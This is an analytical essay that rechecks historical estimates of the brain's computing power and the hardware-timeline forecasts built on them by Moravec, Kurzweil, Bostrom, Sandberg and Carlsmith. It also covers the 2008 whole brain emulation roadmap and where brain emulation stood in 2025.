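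Kurzweil had once expected computers to match the brain's speed before its memory, the opposite of Bostrom's view. In a 1992 column, he predicted that a personal neural computer, built specially to simulate neurons, would match the brain's speed in 2012 and its memory only in 2019. In their study, Sandberg and Bostrom agreed with Bostrom's earlier view that processing speed was the more serious problem for running a brain model in real time.

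These comparisons leave out the time a computer spends moving data. In his 1998 exchange with Hanson, Moravec recalled trying to run a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. Communication delays between the processors limited the program to about 40 MIPS, only twice the speed of the computer on his desk.

### The outliers

Two of the estimates in Sandberg and Bostrom's collection are far higher than the rest. The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 2002 that the brain's computing elements might be its individual protein molecules, possibly 10¹⁷ of them, which gives 10²³ operations per second. In 2006 Jack Tuszynski reached 10²⁸ by treating the building blocks of microtubules, the protein tubes inside cells, as bits that switch in about a nanosecond.

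Both use the same kind of multiplication as Bostrom and Kurzweil, but apply it to much smaller parts. Counting those parts cannot show whether they compute anything that matters to thought.

Rolf Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, gives a reason for doubt that does not depend on biology. At 10²⁸ operations per second, the brain's 25 watts would supply each operation with less than a millionth of that minimum. At Thagard's figure, each operation would get about a twelfth of it. Operations that erase nothing could escape the limit, but a defender of either number would have to explain how warm, noisy tissue performs so many of them.

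The collection's memory estimates also include outliers. John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing, arrived at 10²⁰ bits by assuming that the brain stores every nerve impulse of a lifetime. A 2003 paper by Wang, Liu and colleagues proposed 10⁸⁴³² bits, far more than physics allows any material object to hold, as Sandberg and Bostrom point out. Another outlier is a mistake, because the table lists 1.12 × 10²⁸ bits for a model with 10¹⁵ compartments of 14 bytes each, which comes to only about 10¹⁷ bits.

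| Estimate | Basis | Operations per second | Memory in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas to Bostrom | Synapse counts | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | – |
| Moravec | Retina; one byte per synapse | 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Merkle | Energy | At most 2 × 10¹⁵ | – |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Columns in the cortex; one byte per synapse | 10¹⁶ | 8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Function of brain regions | 10¹⁶ | – |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Detailed simulation of neurons | 10¹⁹ | – |
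| Thomas Landauer | Tests of what people remember | – | About 10⁹ |
| Von Neumann | Every impulse of a lifetime | – | 10²⁰ |
| Thagard | Protein molecules | 10²³ | – |
| Tuszynski | Microtubules | 10²⁸ | 8 × 10¹⁹ |

### Carlsmith's review

Carlsmith's 2020 review for Open Philanthropy covered the same subject much more carefully. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. The "mechanistic" method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signalling, and so includes synapse counting. The "functional" method scales up from a part of the brain that programs can already imitate, as Moravec did. The "limit" method combines the brain's energy budget with Rolf Landauer's principle. The last method, which Carlsmith discussed only briefly, uses the amount of communication within the brain as evidence of how much it computes.

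Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second are more likely than not enough to do everything the brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ at under 10%. That makes Thagard's figure improbable and Tuszynski's more so, although Carlsmith did not consider the energy argument conclusive.

The main figures from the transhumanist debate, Moravec's 10¹⁴, Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ and Bostrom's rounded 10¹⁷, all lie within the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ that Carlsmith found plausible. He also thought the arguments for lower figures were stronger than those for higher ones, which fits Bostrom's use of 10¹⁷ as a ceiling.

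But this confirmation is weaker than it looks, because an estimate can easily fall within a range that spans a factor of 10,000, and Carlsmith relied partly on the same kind of count. He also warned that the experts willing to talk to him may have been more sympathetic than most to low estimates. Neuroscientists still could not record from all the synapses of even one neuron at once, so they could not check directly how much of the signalling a model has to reproduce.

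## Turning a brain estimate into a date

Once a forecaster has settled on a figure for the brain, getting a date for the hardware takes one line of arithmetic:

date = starting year + doubling time × log₂(power required ÷ power available at the start)

The logarithm is the number of times computing power has to double. If matching a brain takes 1,000 times the computing power of today's machine, that number is log₂(1,000), or about 10. The wait is then about ten years if power doubles every year, and about fifteen if it doubles every eighteen months.

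In the formula, Bostrom started from the world's fastest supercomputer, while Moravec and Kurzweil started from whatever computer $1,000 would buy. Bostrom's low estimate of the brain's computing power was the same as Moravec's, so the difference between their dates comes almost entirely from the choice of machine.

### Bostrom's supercomputer

In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer ran at 1.5 × 10¹² ops. Reaching 10¹⁴ ops required a machine about 67 times as powerful, or 6.1 doublings. The table compares the formula's results for Bostrom's two doubling times, 12 and 18 months, with the dates he published.

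| Power required | Doublings | Date at 12 months each | Date at 18 months each | Bostrom's dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ ops | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2004 and 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ ops (rounded) | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | 2015 and 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ ops (unrounded) | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 | 2015 and 2024 |

The later pair of dates fits 2.5 × 10¹⁷ better than the 10¹⁷ he printed. He probably worked out the dates from the unrounded product of his brain estimate and rounded it only in the text. The mismatch for the low estimate is only one year, and it would disappear if he had started from a round 10¹² ops.

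These dates are for the best experimental machine in the world, and Bostrom did not expect AI researchers to have access to it. He allowed up to ten more years for them to get equally powerful computers, depending on their funding. In the slowest case, with the high brain estimate, 18-month doublings and the full ten-year wait, they would have had the hardware in 2034. Bostrom made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the century, which would require at least one of these three assumptions to turn out more favorable.

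Extra money could not have bought much more speed in the short term. The US government had ordered a $94 million machine for its nuclear weapons programme that would run at 3 × 10¹² ops, only twice the record speed. Bostrom also mentioned a project that aimed to reach 10¹³ ops by using a screen saver to borrow the computers of 100,000 volunteers over the Internet, but he left it out of his calculation. Starting from 10¹³ ops would have brought all his dates forward by about three to four years.

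By August 2000 Bostrom thought the hardware was ahead of schedule. IBM planned for its Blue Gene supercomputer to exceed 10¹⁵ ops in about 2005. The formula gives 2007 for that speed with 12-month doublings and 2012 with 18-month ones. But most of Blue Gene's power would come from the number of its processors rather than their speed. Bostrom therefore switched to extrapolating how much computing power a fixed sum, such as $100 million, would buy.

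### What $1,000 would buy

The forecast date depends on the sum the formula assumes will be spent on hardware. If $94 million buys 3 × 10¹² ops, $1,000 buys about 3.2 × 10⁷, or 32 MIPS if one operation counts as one instruction. Reaching 10¹⁴ ops from there takes 21.6 doublings instead of 6.1, which moves the date to 2019 or 2030, depending on the doubling time.

Moravec based his forecast of the 2020s on his own plot of how many MIPS $1,000 would have bought with each of 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. Mechanical and electromechanical calculators improved about a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940, doubling every four years. Electronic computers then improved a millionfold by 1980, doubling every two years. The doubling time fell to 18 months in the 1980s and to about 12 months in the late 1990s. Sandberg, commenting on the paper alongside Hanson, tried fitting a hyperbola, a curve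 that reaches infinity at a particular date, to these figures. He reported that the growth was "just superexponential", meaning faster than exponential but slower than hyperbolic.

A personal computer ran at about 100 MIPS in 1997, a millionth of what Moravec thought a brain required. Closing that gap takes 20 doublings, which at 12 months each would end in about 2018. The 1997 computer cost a few thousand dollars, so a $1,000 machine would take a year or two longer. Moravec's forecast of the 2020s therefore left some room for a slowdown. It corresponds to an average doubling time of between 13 and 19 months, although he thought his chart showed signs of further acceleration.

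Moravec and Bostrom agreed about supercomputers. Moravec wrote that the largest machines of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the human brain's power and that their successors ten years later would be more than powerful enough to match it, but he didn't think anyone would use them for AI.

### The dispute over the price threshold

Moravec's reason was economic. A supercomputer costing tens of millions of dollars can run physical simulations that cheaper machines can't, so using it to imitate one person would be a waste when millions of real people are available. Machines with human abilities would make sense only once they cost less than humans, "say when their 'brains' cost about $1,000".

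The $1,000 price does not follow from the argument. In a small model he sketched for Hanson, Moravec assumed that a researcher costs $100,000 a year. A machine that could do the researcher's job would be worth buying for far more than $1,000. If buyers would pay $100,000 for the hardware, the threshold comes 6.6 doublings earlier, or seven years at the fast rate and ten at the slow one.

David Villa, another commentator, objected that even a $20 million machine would be worth building. One reason was to prove that machines could think, which serious people such as the physicist Roger Penrose still doubted. Physicists spent far more to test one theory of particles against another. Villa's other reason was that if a $20 million machine came close to human-level intelligence, one built for $30 million or $40 million might exceed it. That machine could then help design better and cheaper ones.

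Moravec replied the same day, 19 April 1998. He thought the real cost would be at least hundreds of millions of dollars, because a supercomputer also has to be kept running, and that nobody with that much money believed AI was worth it. He compared the field to atomic physics before the Second World War, an odd interest with little support until the atomic bomb impressed governments. AI had once received national-scale funding, in the 1960s, for projects such as automatic translation and the management of nuclear war, but the computers of the time were much too weak for it to succeed.

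Moravec also had a practical reason for not campaigning. Computing power grows only in proportion to the money spent on it, but exponentially with time. In his model for Hanson, 100-MIPS workstations initially cost $100,000 a year to run, and the cost of computing halves every year. Researchers with workstations get human-equivalent hardware in year 20, while ten researchers with supercomputers costing $10 million a year each get it in year 14. Spending a hundred times as much per machine saves only six years, and Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in that time. He preferred to go on "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020".

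Villa had the better argument about what such a machine would be worth. Comparing its price with the cost of one worker makes little sense if it could help design its successors, and Moravec did not defend the comparison. He replied with a prediction about how funders would behave, which was plausible in 1998 but could prove wrong as soon as they saw AI doing something valuable.

In a 2004 account of his own predictions, Moravec described how he had lowered the budget he expected for a human-equivalent computer while raising his estimate of the brain's computing power.

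| When he made the forecast | Brain estimate | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² ops | Project on the scale of the Apollo programme, a few billion dollars | About ten years later |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² ops | Supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | About 20 years later |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ ops | $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ ops | $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

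Over these 24 years the brain estimate rose a hundredfold, which adds 6.6 doublings. The budget fell from a few billion dollars to $1,000, which adds more than 20. Most of the delay in his forecasts therefore came from giving up hope of a large project rather than from learning that the brain was more powerful. Between the last two rows the requirement rose tenfold and the budget fell tenfold, yet the date hardly moved, because data from the 1990s showed the price of computing falling faster than before.

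### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

Kurzweil also tracked how much computing power $1,000 would buy. His chart of 49 machines showed computing power per dollar doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2000. He assumed in his forecast that the doubling time would keep shrinking, whereas Bostrom had used fixed doubling times.

His explanation has two stages. In the first, the power of computers (V) is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build them (W), and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V, because engineers use computers to design better computers:

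V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so this gives an ordinary fixed doubling time. In the second stage, Kurzweil adds the resources that people devote to computing (N), which also grow exponentially:

N = c₃e^(c₄t) and dW/dt = c₂NV

Now the growth rate itself rises exponentially, which produces what he calls a double exponential. The 2001 essay makes an algebra error at this point, so the exponent in its final formula grows only with the square of time instead of exponentially. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* has the correct solution.

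The mistake doesn't affect his dates, because he took them from a separate curve that he had fitted to the data:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For the year 2000 this gives 10^9.4, or about 2.5 billion. The implied doubling time falls from four years in 1900 to 14.5 months in 2000, 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2049. The table lists the dates Kurzweil took from this curve alongside others he gave elsewhere.

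| What the money buys | Date from the curve | Other dates Kurzweil gave |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain, for $1,000 | 2023 | Around 2020 |
| One human brain, for one cent | 2037 | – |
| All human brains, for $1,000 | 2049 | Mid-2040s, 2050 and 2055 |
| All human brains, for one cent | 2059 | – |

The date in the third row is for matching 10 billion brains rather than one, which would take 2 × 10²⁶ calculations per second. Moravec's date of 2050 in *Rise of the Robots* is for robots that would start to rival human intelligence, not for the computers inside them.

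Halving the brain estimate in 2005 made little difference to the date because this curve doubles in less than a year around 2023. It reaches 10¹⁶ in late 2022 and 2 × 10¹⁶ in late 2023, and "around 2023" covers both.

The other dates are less consistent. The 2001 essay says in its main text that personal computers will match the brain around 2020, although its curve gives them only about 6% of the required power by then. Kurzweil repeated the 2020 date in Forbes in August 2005, this time citing the semiconductor industry's projections, according to The Kurzweil Library. He used it again in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), where the date for matching all human brains became 2055, "off by a year or two" at most. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of his 2005 book, the book's main text gives the mid-2040s for the same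 milestone. The difference of about a decade is not large for a forecast of this kind, but it is much larger than the margin of error he gave.

Kurzweil predicted that a supercomputer would match the computing power of the human brain in 2010. He started from IBM's plans for Blue Gene, which was expected to perform 10¹⁵ calculations per second in 2005, a twentieth of his estimate for the brain. A twentyfold increase takes 4.3 doublings, so supercomputer power would have to double about every 14 months to reach his estimate by 2010.

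The acceleration matters much less for the first milestone than for the later ones. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 value of 14.5 months, $1,000 of computing would match one human brain around 2028, about four years later than on the accelerating curve, and all human brains around 2068, almost twenty years later. The later dates therefore depend heavily on the second stage of the theory, which assumes that spending on computing keeps rising exponentially and that every extra calculation adds as much to engineers' knowledge as the last. The curve's close match with twentieth-century data is weak evidence for these assumptions, since Kurzweil chose its three constants to fit the data.

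### How far an error moves the date

Kurzweil did not think an error in his brain estimate would matter much. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the record of a panel discussion, Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil supposed. Kurzweil answered that an error of a factor of a thousand would delay the date by nine years, a factor of a million by seventeen, and a factor of a billion by twenty-six.

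His arithmetic is correct for a doubling time of a little over ten months. But no one had yet seen computing improve that fast for long, and at slower rates the same errors shift the date by more years. The last column uses the slower trend for ordinary computers.

| Brain estimate too low by a factor of | Kurzweil's delay | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Tenfold every 6.4 years |
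|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 years | 10 years | 15 years | 19 years |
| 1 million | 17 years | 20 years | 30 years | 38 years |
| 1 billion | 26 years | 30 years | 45 years | 58 years |

Kurzweil was right that exponential growth reduces the effect of errors in the brain estimate on the forecast date. It doesn't do the same for errors in the growth rate, because the formula multiplies the doubling time by the number of doublings. Moravec's forecast needed about 20 doublings. If each takes 18 months instead of 12, the hardware arrives ten years later, the same delay that a thousandfold underestimate of the brain's computing power would cause at the faster rate. Most of the debate about these forecasts concerned neurons and synapses, but a six-month difference in the doubling time could matter as much as anything in the neuroscience.

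The same table also applies to the price threshold. Paying $1 million for a machine instead of $1,000 brings the date forward by as many years as a thousandfold underestimate of the brain's computing power would delay it.

### How long the trend could be trusted

All these calculations assume that the growth continues until the date they produce. Bostrom doubted that anyone could rely on Moore's law for more than about fifteen years, or past 2012. He thought the past record of growth would not be a good reason to expect more after that, though he did not predict that growth would stop. His dates for the low brain estimate, 2004 to 2008, come before 2012, but the dates for his high estimate come after it, as do Moravec's 2020s and all of Kurzweil's dates for a $1,000 machine.

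He was cautious for several reasons. Existing silicon technology would reach its physical limit in about 2007. The industry was also spending more and more to keep up the pace. A modern chip factory could cost over $2 billion, and microchip research took $20 billion to $30 billion a year. Spending could not grow like that forever. Even colonising space could not sustain exponential growth indefinitely, because the resources within reach would grow at most with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than exponential growth.

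The physicist Michio Kaku (1999), in *Technological Notes*, doubted that Moore's law would last past 2020. He argued that transistors would by then be so small that silicon would no longer be stable, and that the possible replacements were all speculative. If the law did hold, he wrote, chips would match the brain by 2050, at 500 trillion bytes per second. That date doesn't fit the 18-month doubling time in the same article. Together they imply that a chip in 1999 handled only about 30,000 bytes per second, when even the first Macintosh of 1984 ran at half a million instructions per second. Starting from a more realistic 500 million bytes per second in 1999, the same doubling time gives a date of about 2029.

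Moravec had heard such warnings in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across and experienced engineers published many articles explaining why progress was about to end. Chips then improved faster than ever. Moravec wrote that the solutions already existed in research laboratories, but the engineers busy perfecting existing methods had barely noticed them. He expected the problems that worried engineers in 1996, when details were approaching 0.1 micrometres, to be solved in the same way. The solution he favoured most was single-electron transistors, which use the wave behaviour of electrons and work better as they get smaller. So far they had mostly worked at a few degrees above absolute zero, but at about 0.01 micrometres they would work at room temperature.

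He thought that existing techniques would keep working for another decade and produce chips of more than 100,000 MIPS. Such a chip would have a thousandth of the computing power he estimated for the brain, so about half of the 20 doublings in his forecast depended on devices that industry did not yet know how to manufacture. His deadline was generous, though, because if those chips arrived in 2008 at an affordable price, the remaining ten doublings could take two years each and still be complete before 2030.

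Kurzweil relied on a longer history. He argued that each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all, and that a new one takes over when the old one flattens out. He expected three-dimensional circuits to replace flat chips, perhaps using carbon nanotubes, which already worked in the laboratory. He estimated that one cubic inch of such circuits could do a million times as much computing as a brain.

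Bostrom accepted that progress in computing had continued through several changes of technology and that good candidates existed for the next. But he pointed out that studies of what is physically possible show, at best, what people will build if they want to, not when they will build it. The earlier changes do not settle the timing either, because the doubling time in Kurzweil's own data ranged from one to three years. At those rates, a forecast that needs 20 doublings could take anywhere from 20 to 60 years to come true.

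## Detailed brain emulation and the dates near 2050

Moravec, Kurzweil and, in 1998, Bostrom asked when a computer could do what a brain does. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom asked when a computer could run a copy of a particular person's brain, which is much harder. A copy has to keep the person's memories and skills. Nobody knows exactly how the brain stores these, so the safest course is to reproduce the biology in detail. This raises the computing requirement from Moravec's 10¹⁴ instructions per second to between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOPS.

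The authors distinguished a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal steps that cause them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style convincingly. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent a memory, whereas an emulation would either remember the event or say that it could not.

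### How much detail a copy needs

The roadmap grew out of a workshop in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. The participants included specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing, and several people from the older debate, including Hanson, Merkle and Robert Freitas. One participant, John Fiala, proposed a scale of emulation levels, which Sandberg and Bostrom adapted. The scale runs from level 1, the abstract modules of classic AI, down to level 11, the quantum behaviour of molecules. Finer levels need far more computing power but less understanding, because the physics of small parts is simpler than the functions of whole brain regions.

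In an informal poll, most participants thought that an emulation would need something between levels 4 and 6:

- Level 4 treats each neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold. The model tracks every firing and the changing state of every synapse.
- Level 5 divides each neuron into about 10,000 compartments and calculates the voltages, currents and ion channels in each one.
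- Level 6 uses ten times as many compartments and adds the concentrations of about a hundred chemicals in each.

Two participants thought that coarser models would be enough. Two others suspected that the first emulations might need details from levels 8 or 9, such as the states of individual protein complexes and their locations in the cell. Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to one person's brain required at least level 4, and that a full account of what neurons compute probably required level 6 or finer. An informal poll of people attending a brain emulation workshop is weak evidence, but little better evidence was available.

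All of these answers assume that a suitable level of detail exists. Someone can emulate an old computer by copying how it handles bits, without modelling the currents in its wires, because the small-scale electrical details don't affect the logic. Physicists call this scale separation. Turbulent fluids lack it, so predicting the large swirls means simulating the small ones too. If the brain also lacked it, whole brain emulation would be infeasible, as the authors acknowledged.

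The table shows their dates for the three levels. The last column is a recalculation, explained below.

| Level | Computing required (FLOPS) | Ordinary computers, $1 million | Supercomputers, as published | Supercomputers, recalculated for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, firing neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 | 2026 |
| 5, electrical detail | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 | 2041 |
| 6, chemical detail | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 | 2052 |

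### Checking the dates

For ordinary computers, Sandberg and Bostrom fitted a curve to historical prices. With MFLOPS standing for millions of FLOPS, it is:

MFLOPS per dollar = 2.33 × 10^(0.88 × (year − 2007) / 5.6)

The 5.6 is the decade time in years for MIPS per dollar, and the 0.88 allows for FLOPS having grown slightly more slowly than MIPS. The date for level 4 follows in four steps:

1. The machine needs 10¹⁸ FLOPS, or 10¹² MFLOPS. For $1 million, that means 10⁶ MFLOPS per dollar.
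2. Dividing 10⁶ by the 2007 value of 2.33 leaves an improvement of about 430,000 times, or 5.63 powers of ten.
3. Each power of ten takes 5.6 ÷ 0.88 = 6.36 years, so the wait is 35.8 years.
4. Adding this to 2007 gives 2042.8, which the authors printed as 2042.

The same steps reproduce the dates for levels 5 and 6.

The supercomputer dates do not work out so neatly. Their formula is:

MFLOPS per dollar = 10.26 × 10^((year − 2008) / 3.7)

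The starting value comes from Roadrunner, the fastest computer of 2008, which delivered about 10¹⁵ FLOPS for roughly $100 million. With a budget of $1 million, the formula gives 2026 for level 4, but the published date is 2019. The other two dates are also seven to eight years too early. The formula allows that much time for a hundredfold improvement, and all three published dates are correct for a budget of $100 million. The authors appear to have calculated the column for a machine at Roadrunner's price and then labelled it $1 million. The level 3 entry supports this reading, because it gives 2008 as the date for 10¹⁵ FLOPS and the footnote cites Roadrunner.

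The wrong label also makes the adjustment for bigger budgets wrong. For a project spending $1 billion, the paper advises subtracting 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates, which is correct if those dates assume $1 million. Subtracting 11.1 years from 2019 implies that $1 billion could have bought a level 4 machine in 2008, but at Roadrunner's price it would have bought about a hundredth of one. Subtracting 11.1 years from the recalculated date gives 2015.

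A more basic problem with the supercomputer trend is that its decade time of 3.7 years comes from the Top500 list, which records the machines' speed but not their cost. The fastest machines improved so quickly partly because each generation had more processors, and more processors normally cost more. Using the same rate for computing power per dollar assumes that the price of a top machine stays constant. The formula's only price is Roadrunner's, so even the recalculated supercomputer dates are probably somewhat optimistic.

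Some of the FLOPS figures are doubtful too. The inputs for level 4 are 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations per connection and 1,000 time steps per second, which multiply to 10¹⁹ rather than 10¹⁸. For level 5, the authors assume 10¹⁵ compartments and 1,000 operations per compartment per millisecond, which gives 10²¹ operations per second, a tenth of the published figure. They themselves called their estimates "quite debatable".

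One simulation suggests that the published figure for level 4 is about right. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich ran a model with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 ordinary processors. Simulating one second of brain activity took 4.2 million seconds, or about seven weeks. Assuming one operation per clock cycle, that is about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per simulated second. The model resembled a human brain only in size, because its neurons were highly simplified and connected at random.

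### What "before mid-century" depends on

The roadmap's best-known conclusion is that "if electrophysiological models are enough", human brain emulations "should be possible before mid-century". Electrophysiological models are level 5. After the correction, the supercomputer trend still supports this conclusion, since it puts a $1 million level 5 machine in 2041. The trend for ordinary computers puts it in 2068, and it would take a budget of about $1 billion to bring that forward to 2049. If emulation requires level 6, a $1 million machine would arrive after mid-century on both trends.

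Sandberg and Bostrom were also unsure how fast ordinary computers would improve. Their formula uses a decade time (the time needed for a tenfold improvement) of 5.6 years, but they gave a range of 3.5 to 8.7 years. Under that range, the level 5 machine would arrive between 2045 and 2102.

Grace (2015), a blog post on the cost of brain-scale hardware, redid the calculation with newer prices. At those prices, renting enough computing for levels 4, 5 and 6 would have cost about $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour. If prices fell tenfold every four years, the hardware would compete with a worker paid $100 an hour in 2027, 2043 and 2055. These dates are within three years of those in the recalculated supercomputer column. They agree partly because the two calculations assume similar rates of improvement, with a tenfold gain every 4 years in one and every 3.7 years in the other, but Grace's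 starting prices were new.

A slower price trend also delays the dates based on modest estimates of the computing power required. On the roadmap's formula for ordinary computers, $1,000 would not buy Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second until about 2036, if one instruction counts as one floating-point operation, whereas Moravec expected it in the 2020s. The dates for emulation are therefore late both because it requires more computing power and because the assumed fall in prices is slower. The $1 million budget offsets only part of the delay.

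### Blue Brain

Bostrom had made a rough estimate for a detailed brain model before the workshop. In May 2005 the Brain Mind Institute in Switzerland and IBM launched the Blue Brain project to build an accurate software copy of a neocortical column, a small cylinder of cortex. The column would have 10,000 neurons with realistic shapes and working ion channels, connected by 10 million to 100 million synapses. The researchers planned to run it in real time on a computer capable of 22.8 × 10¹² FLOPS, and to model the whole brain later.

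In a postscript that October, Bostrom scaled this up to the whole brain and got about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. By his own neuron count, the answer should be ten times higher:

22.8 × 10¹² ÷ 10,000 neurons = 2.28 × 10⁹ per neuron

2.28 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ neurons = 2.3 × 10²⁰ operations per second

His figure would be right for a brain of 10¹⁰ neurons, so he may have used a lower count or dropped a zero. Scaling by synapses doesn't produce his figure either, because the 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses assumed in his 1998 paper give between 10²⁰ and 10²¹. He described his figure as two orders of magnitude above his original estimate for modelling each neuron, but the corrected figure is more than three above it.

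At the doubling times Bostrom used, the error shifts the forecast date by three to five years. The corrected figure can also be used to check the roadmap's estimate for level 5, since Blue Brain modelled neurons in that kind of detail. It is about a quarter of the 10²¹ that the roadmap's inputs seem to imply, and about a fortieth of the published 10²².

Bostrom thought that a successful Blue Brain would give "hard evidence of an upper bound" on the computing power needed for human intelligence. A whole-brain model that behaved intelligently would do so, but a working model of a single column would show only how much computing power it takes to run that column. It would leave open whether many such columns, wired together, would think.

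### Moravec's robots and the supposed revision

Moravec's date of 2050 for robots appears in the subtitle of his December 1999 article in Scientific American and did not come from emulation. But in the text, he expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040, and thought that robots would overtake people well before 2050. He imagined four generations of robots with the computing power of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human, the last of which would need his usual estimate of 100 million MIPS.

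According to Grace, Moravec had lengthened his forecast by 2009, apparently because computer prices were no longer falling as quickly. The text she cites is an updated version of the same article, which Scientific American printed in 2008 and put online the following year. Comparing the two versions shows no such revision:

| | 1999 version | 2008 version |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power available | Near 1,000 MIPS | About 10,000 MIPS |
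| Years needed to close the gap | 30 or 40 | 20 or 30 |
| Implied date | 2029 to 2039 | 2028 to 2038 |
| Robot with human intellect | By 2040 | By 2040 |

In both versions, Moravec writes that "cost and size reductions have abated" since 1990. He was describing what researchers bought. Until 1990, they used progress to get cheaper and smaller computers with the same power, about 1 MIPS. Afterwards, they spent about as much as before and got faster ones. Computing power per dollar kept improving, and in both versions he reports that it doubled every year in the 1990s. If Moravec did push back his 1998 forecast of the 2020s, he had done so by the end of 1999.

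The prices he quotes show a slowdown, however. In 1999 a $1,600 Apple laptop ran at just over 500 MIPS, and in 2008 a $1,099 one ran at about 10,000. Computing power per dollar therefore grew nearly thirtyfold in about nine years, doubling in a little under two years on average. The slowdown did not change his date because he had already allowed for it. Closing a millionfold gap in 30 to 40 years requires a doubling only every 18 to 24 months, much slower than the pace he reported for the 1990s.

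He did raise his estimates of the computing power needed for simpler robots. In 1999 he thought 1,000 MIPS would be enough to guide a mobile robot reliably through unfamiliar surroundings, but in 2008 he put the figure at 10,000. He also raised the requirement for a lizard-like robot from 5,000 MIPS to 20,000, but he kept the date of 2010.

Other forecasters gave dates around mid-century without publishing a calculation based on the brain. *Robots are narrowing the gap with humans* (Boyd, 2009) reports that Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, said closing the mental gap between people and machines would take at least until 2050. Gordon Moore, whose law most of these forecasts relied on, doubted that a robot could ever successfully impersonate a human.

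### Copying a brain without understanding it

Emulation appealed to transhumanists partly because it seemed to offer a way around the software problem. Writing an intelligent program requires knowing how intelligence works, but Sandberg and Bostrom argued that emulating a brain requires only a database of its parts and connections, plus the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. If the parts behave correctly, intelligence should emerge even if no one can explain it.

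To emulate a brain, researchers would still have to know which details matter, how each kind of neuron and synapse behaves, and enough about the brain as a whole to tell whether the copy was working. The approach replaces one very hard theoretical problem with a large amount of measurement and engineering, which falls into three stages.

The first stage is scanning, and the method the roadmap describes as most practical destroys the brain. Technicians would preserve the brain chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The workshop participants agreed on a resolution of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, fine enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres. A complete set of images at a similar resolution would fill a billion terabytes. On the roadmap's trend, $1 million would not buy that much memory before 2043, so software would probably have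 to compress the images into traced shapes.

Programs must then turn the images into a model by correcting distortions, tracing every fibre from slice to slice, finding the synapses, identifying the type of each cell and estimating the strength of each connection. The last task is especially difficult because electron microscopes show a cell's shape in fine detail but little of its chemistry. Nobody knew in 2008 how much of a neuron's behaviour could be worked out from its appearance.

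The final stage is to run the model with a simulated body and surroundings, so that it has something to sense and do. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* estimates that a convincing virtual environment would take several hundred teraFLOPS, less than a thousandth of what even a level 4 brain model requires.

The computer industry would supply faster machines whatever happened to brain research. Few researchers worked on automated scanning of large volumes of tissue, which had no mass market, and Sandberg and Bostrom called this group of technologies the hardest to forecast. Their dates cover only the computers. Even so, they thought that limited computing power and limited money for scanning facilities were most likely to hold emulation back. They saw no obstacle to trying to emulate an invertebrate straight away.

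### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Seventeen years later, a lack of data had turned out to be the tighter constraint. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, researchers had complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, of several adult fruit flies. They had also scanned whole brains of larval zebrafish but were still correcting the results. Recording activity in a living brain was harder, and nobody had captured the individual signals of more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once in any species. Researchers seldom had wiring and activity data from the same animal, and without both they could not determine how the neurons in a model should behave.

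Hardware had progressed comparatively well. A single graphics processor could simulate an insect's entire nervous system, and large clusters had run simplified models approaching the size of a human brain. For mammals, the main hardware limits were now memory and the speed of moving data between processors. Bostrom in 1998 and the roadmap had both predicted that the main limit would be raw processing power.

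The cost of mapping a neuron had fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the roundworm *C. elegans*, the first animal with a complete wiring diagram, to about $100 for larval zebrafish. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping the 10¹¹ neurons of a human brain would cost $10 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace because they are larger and more intricate. Whether the computer costs $1 million or $100 million hardly matters by comparison. Fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain emulation, and they still did not know which biological details a faithful copy needs, a question the workshop had tried to settle with a poll.

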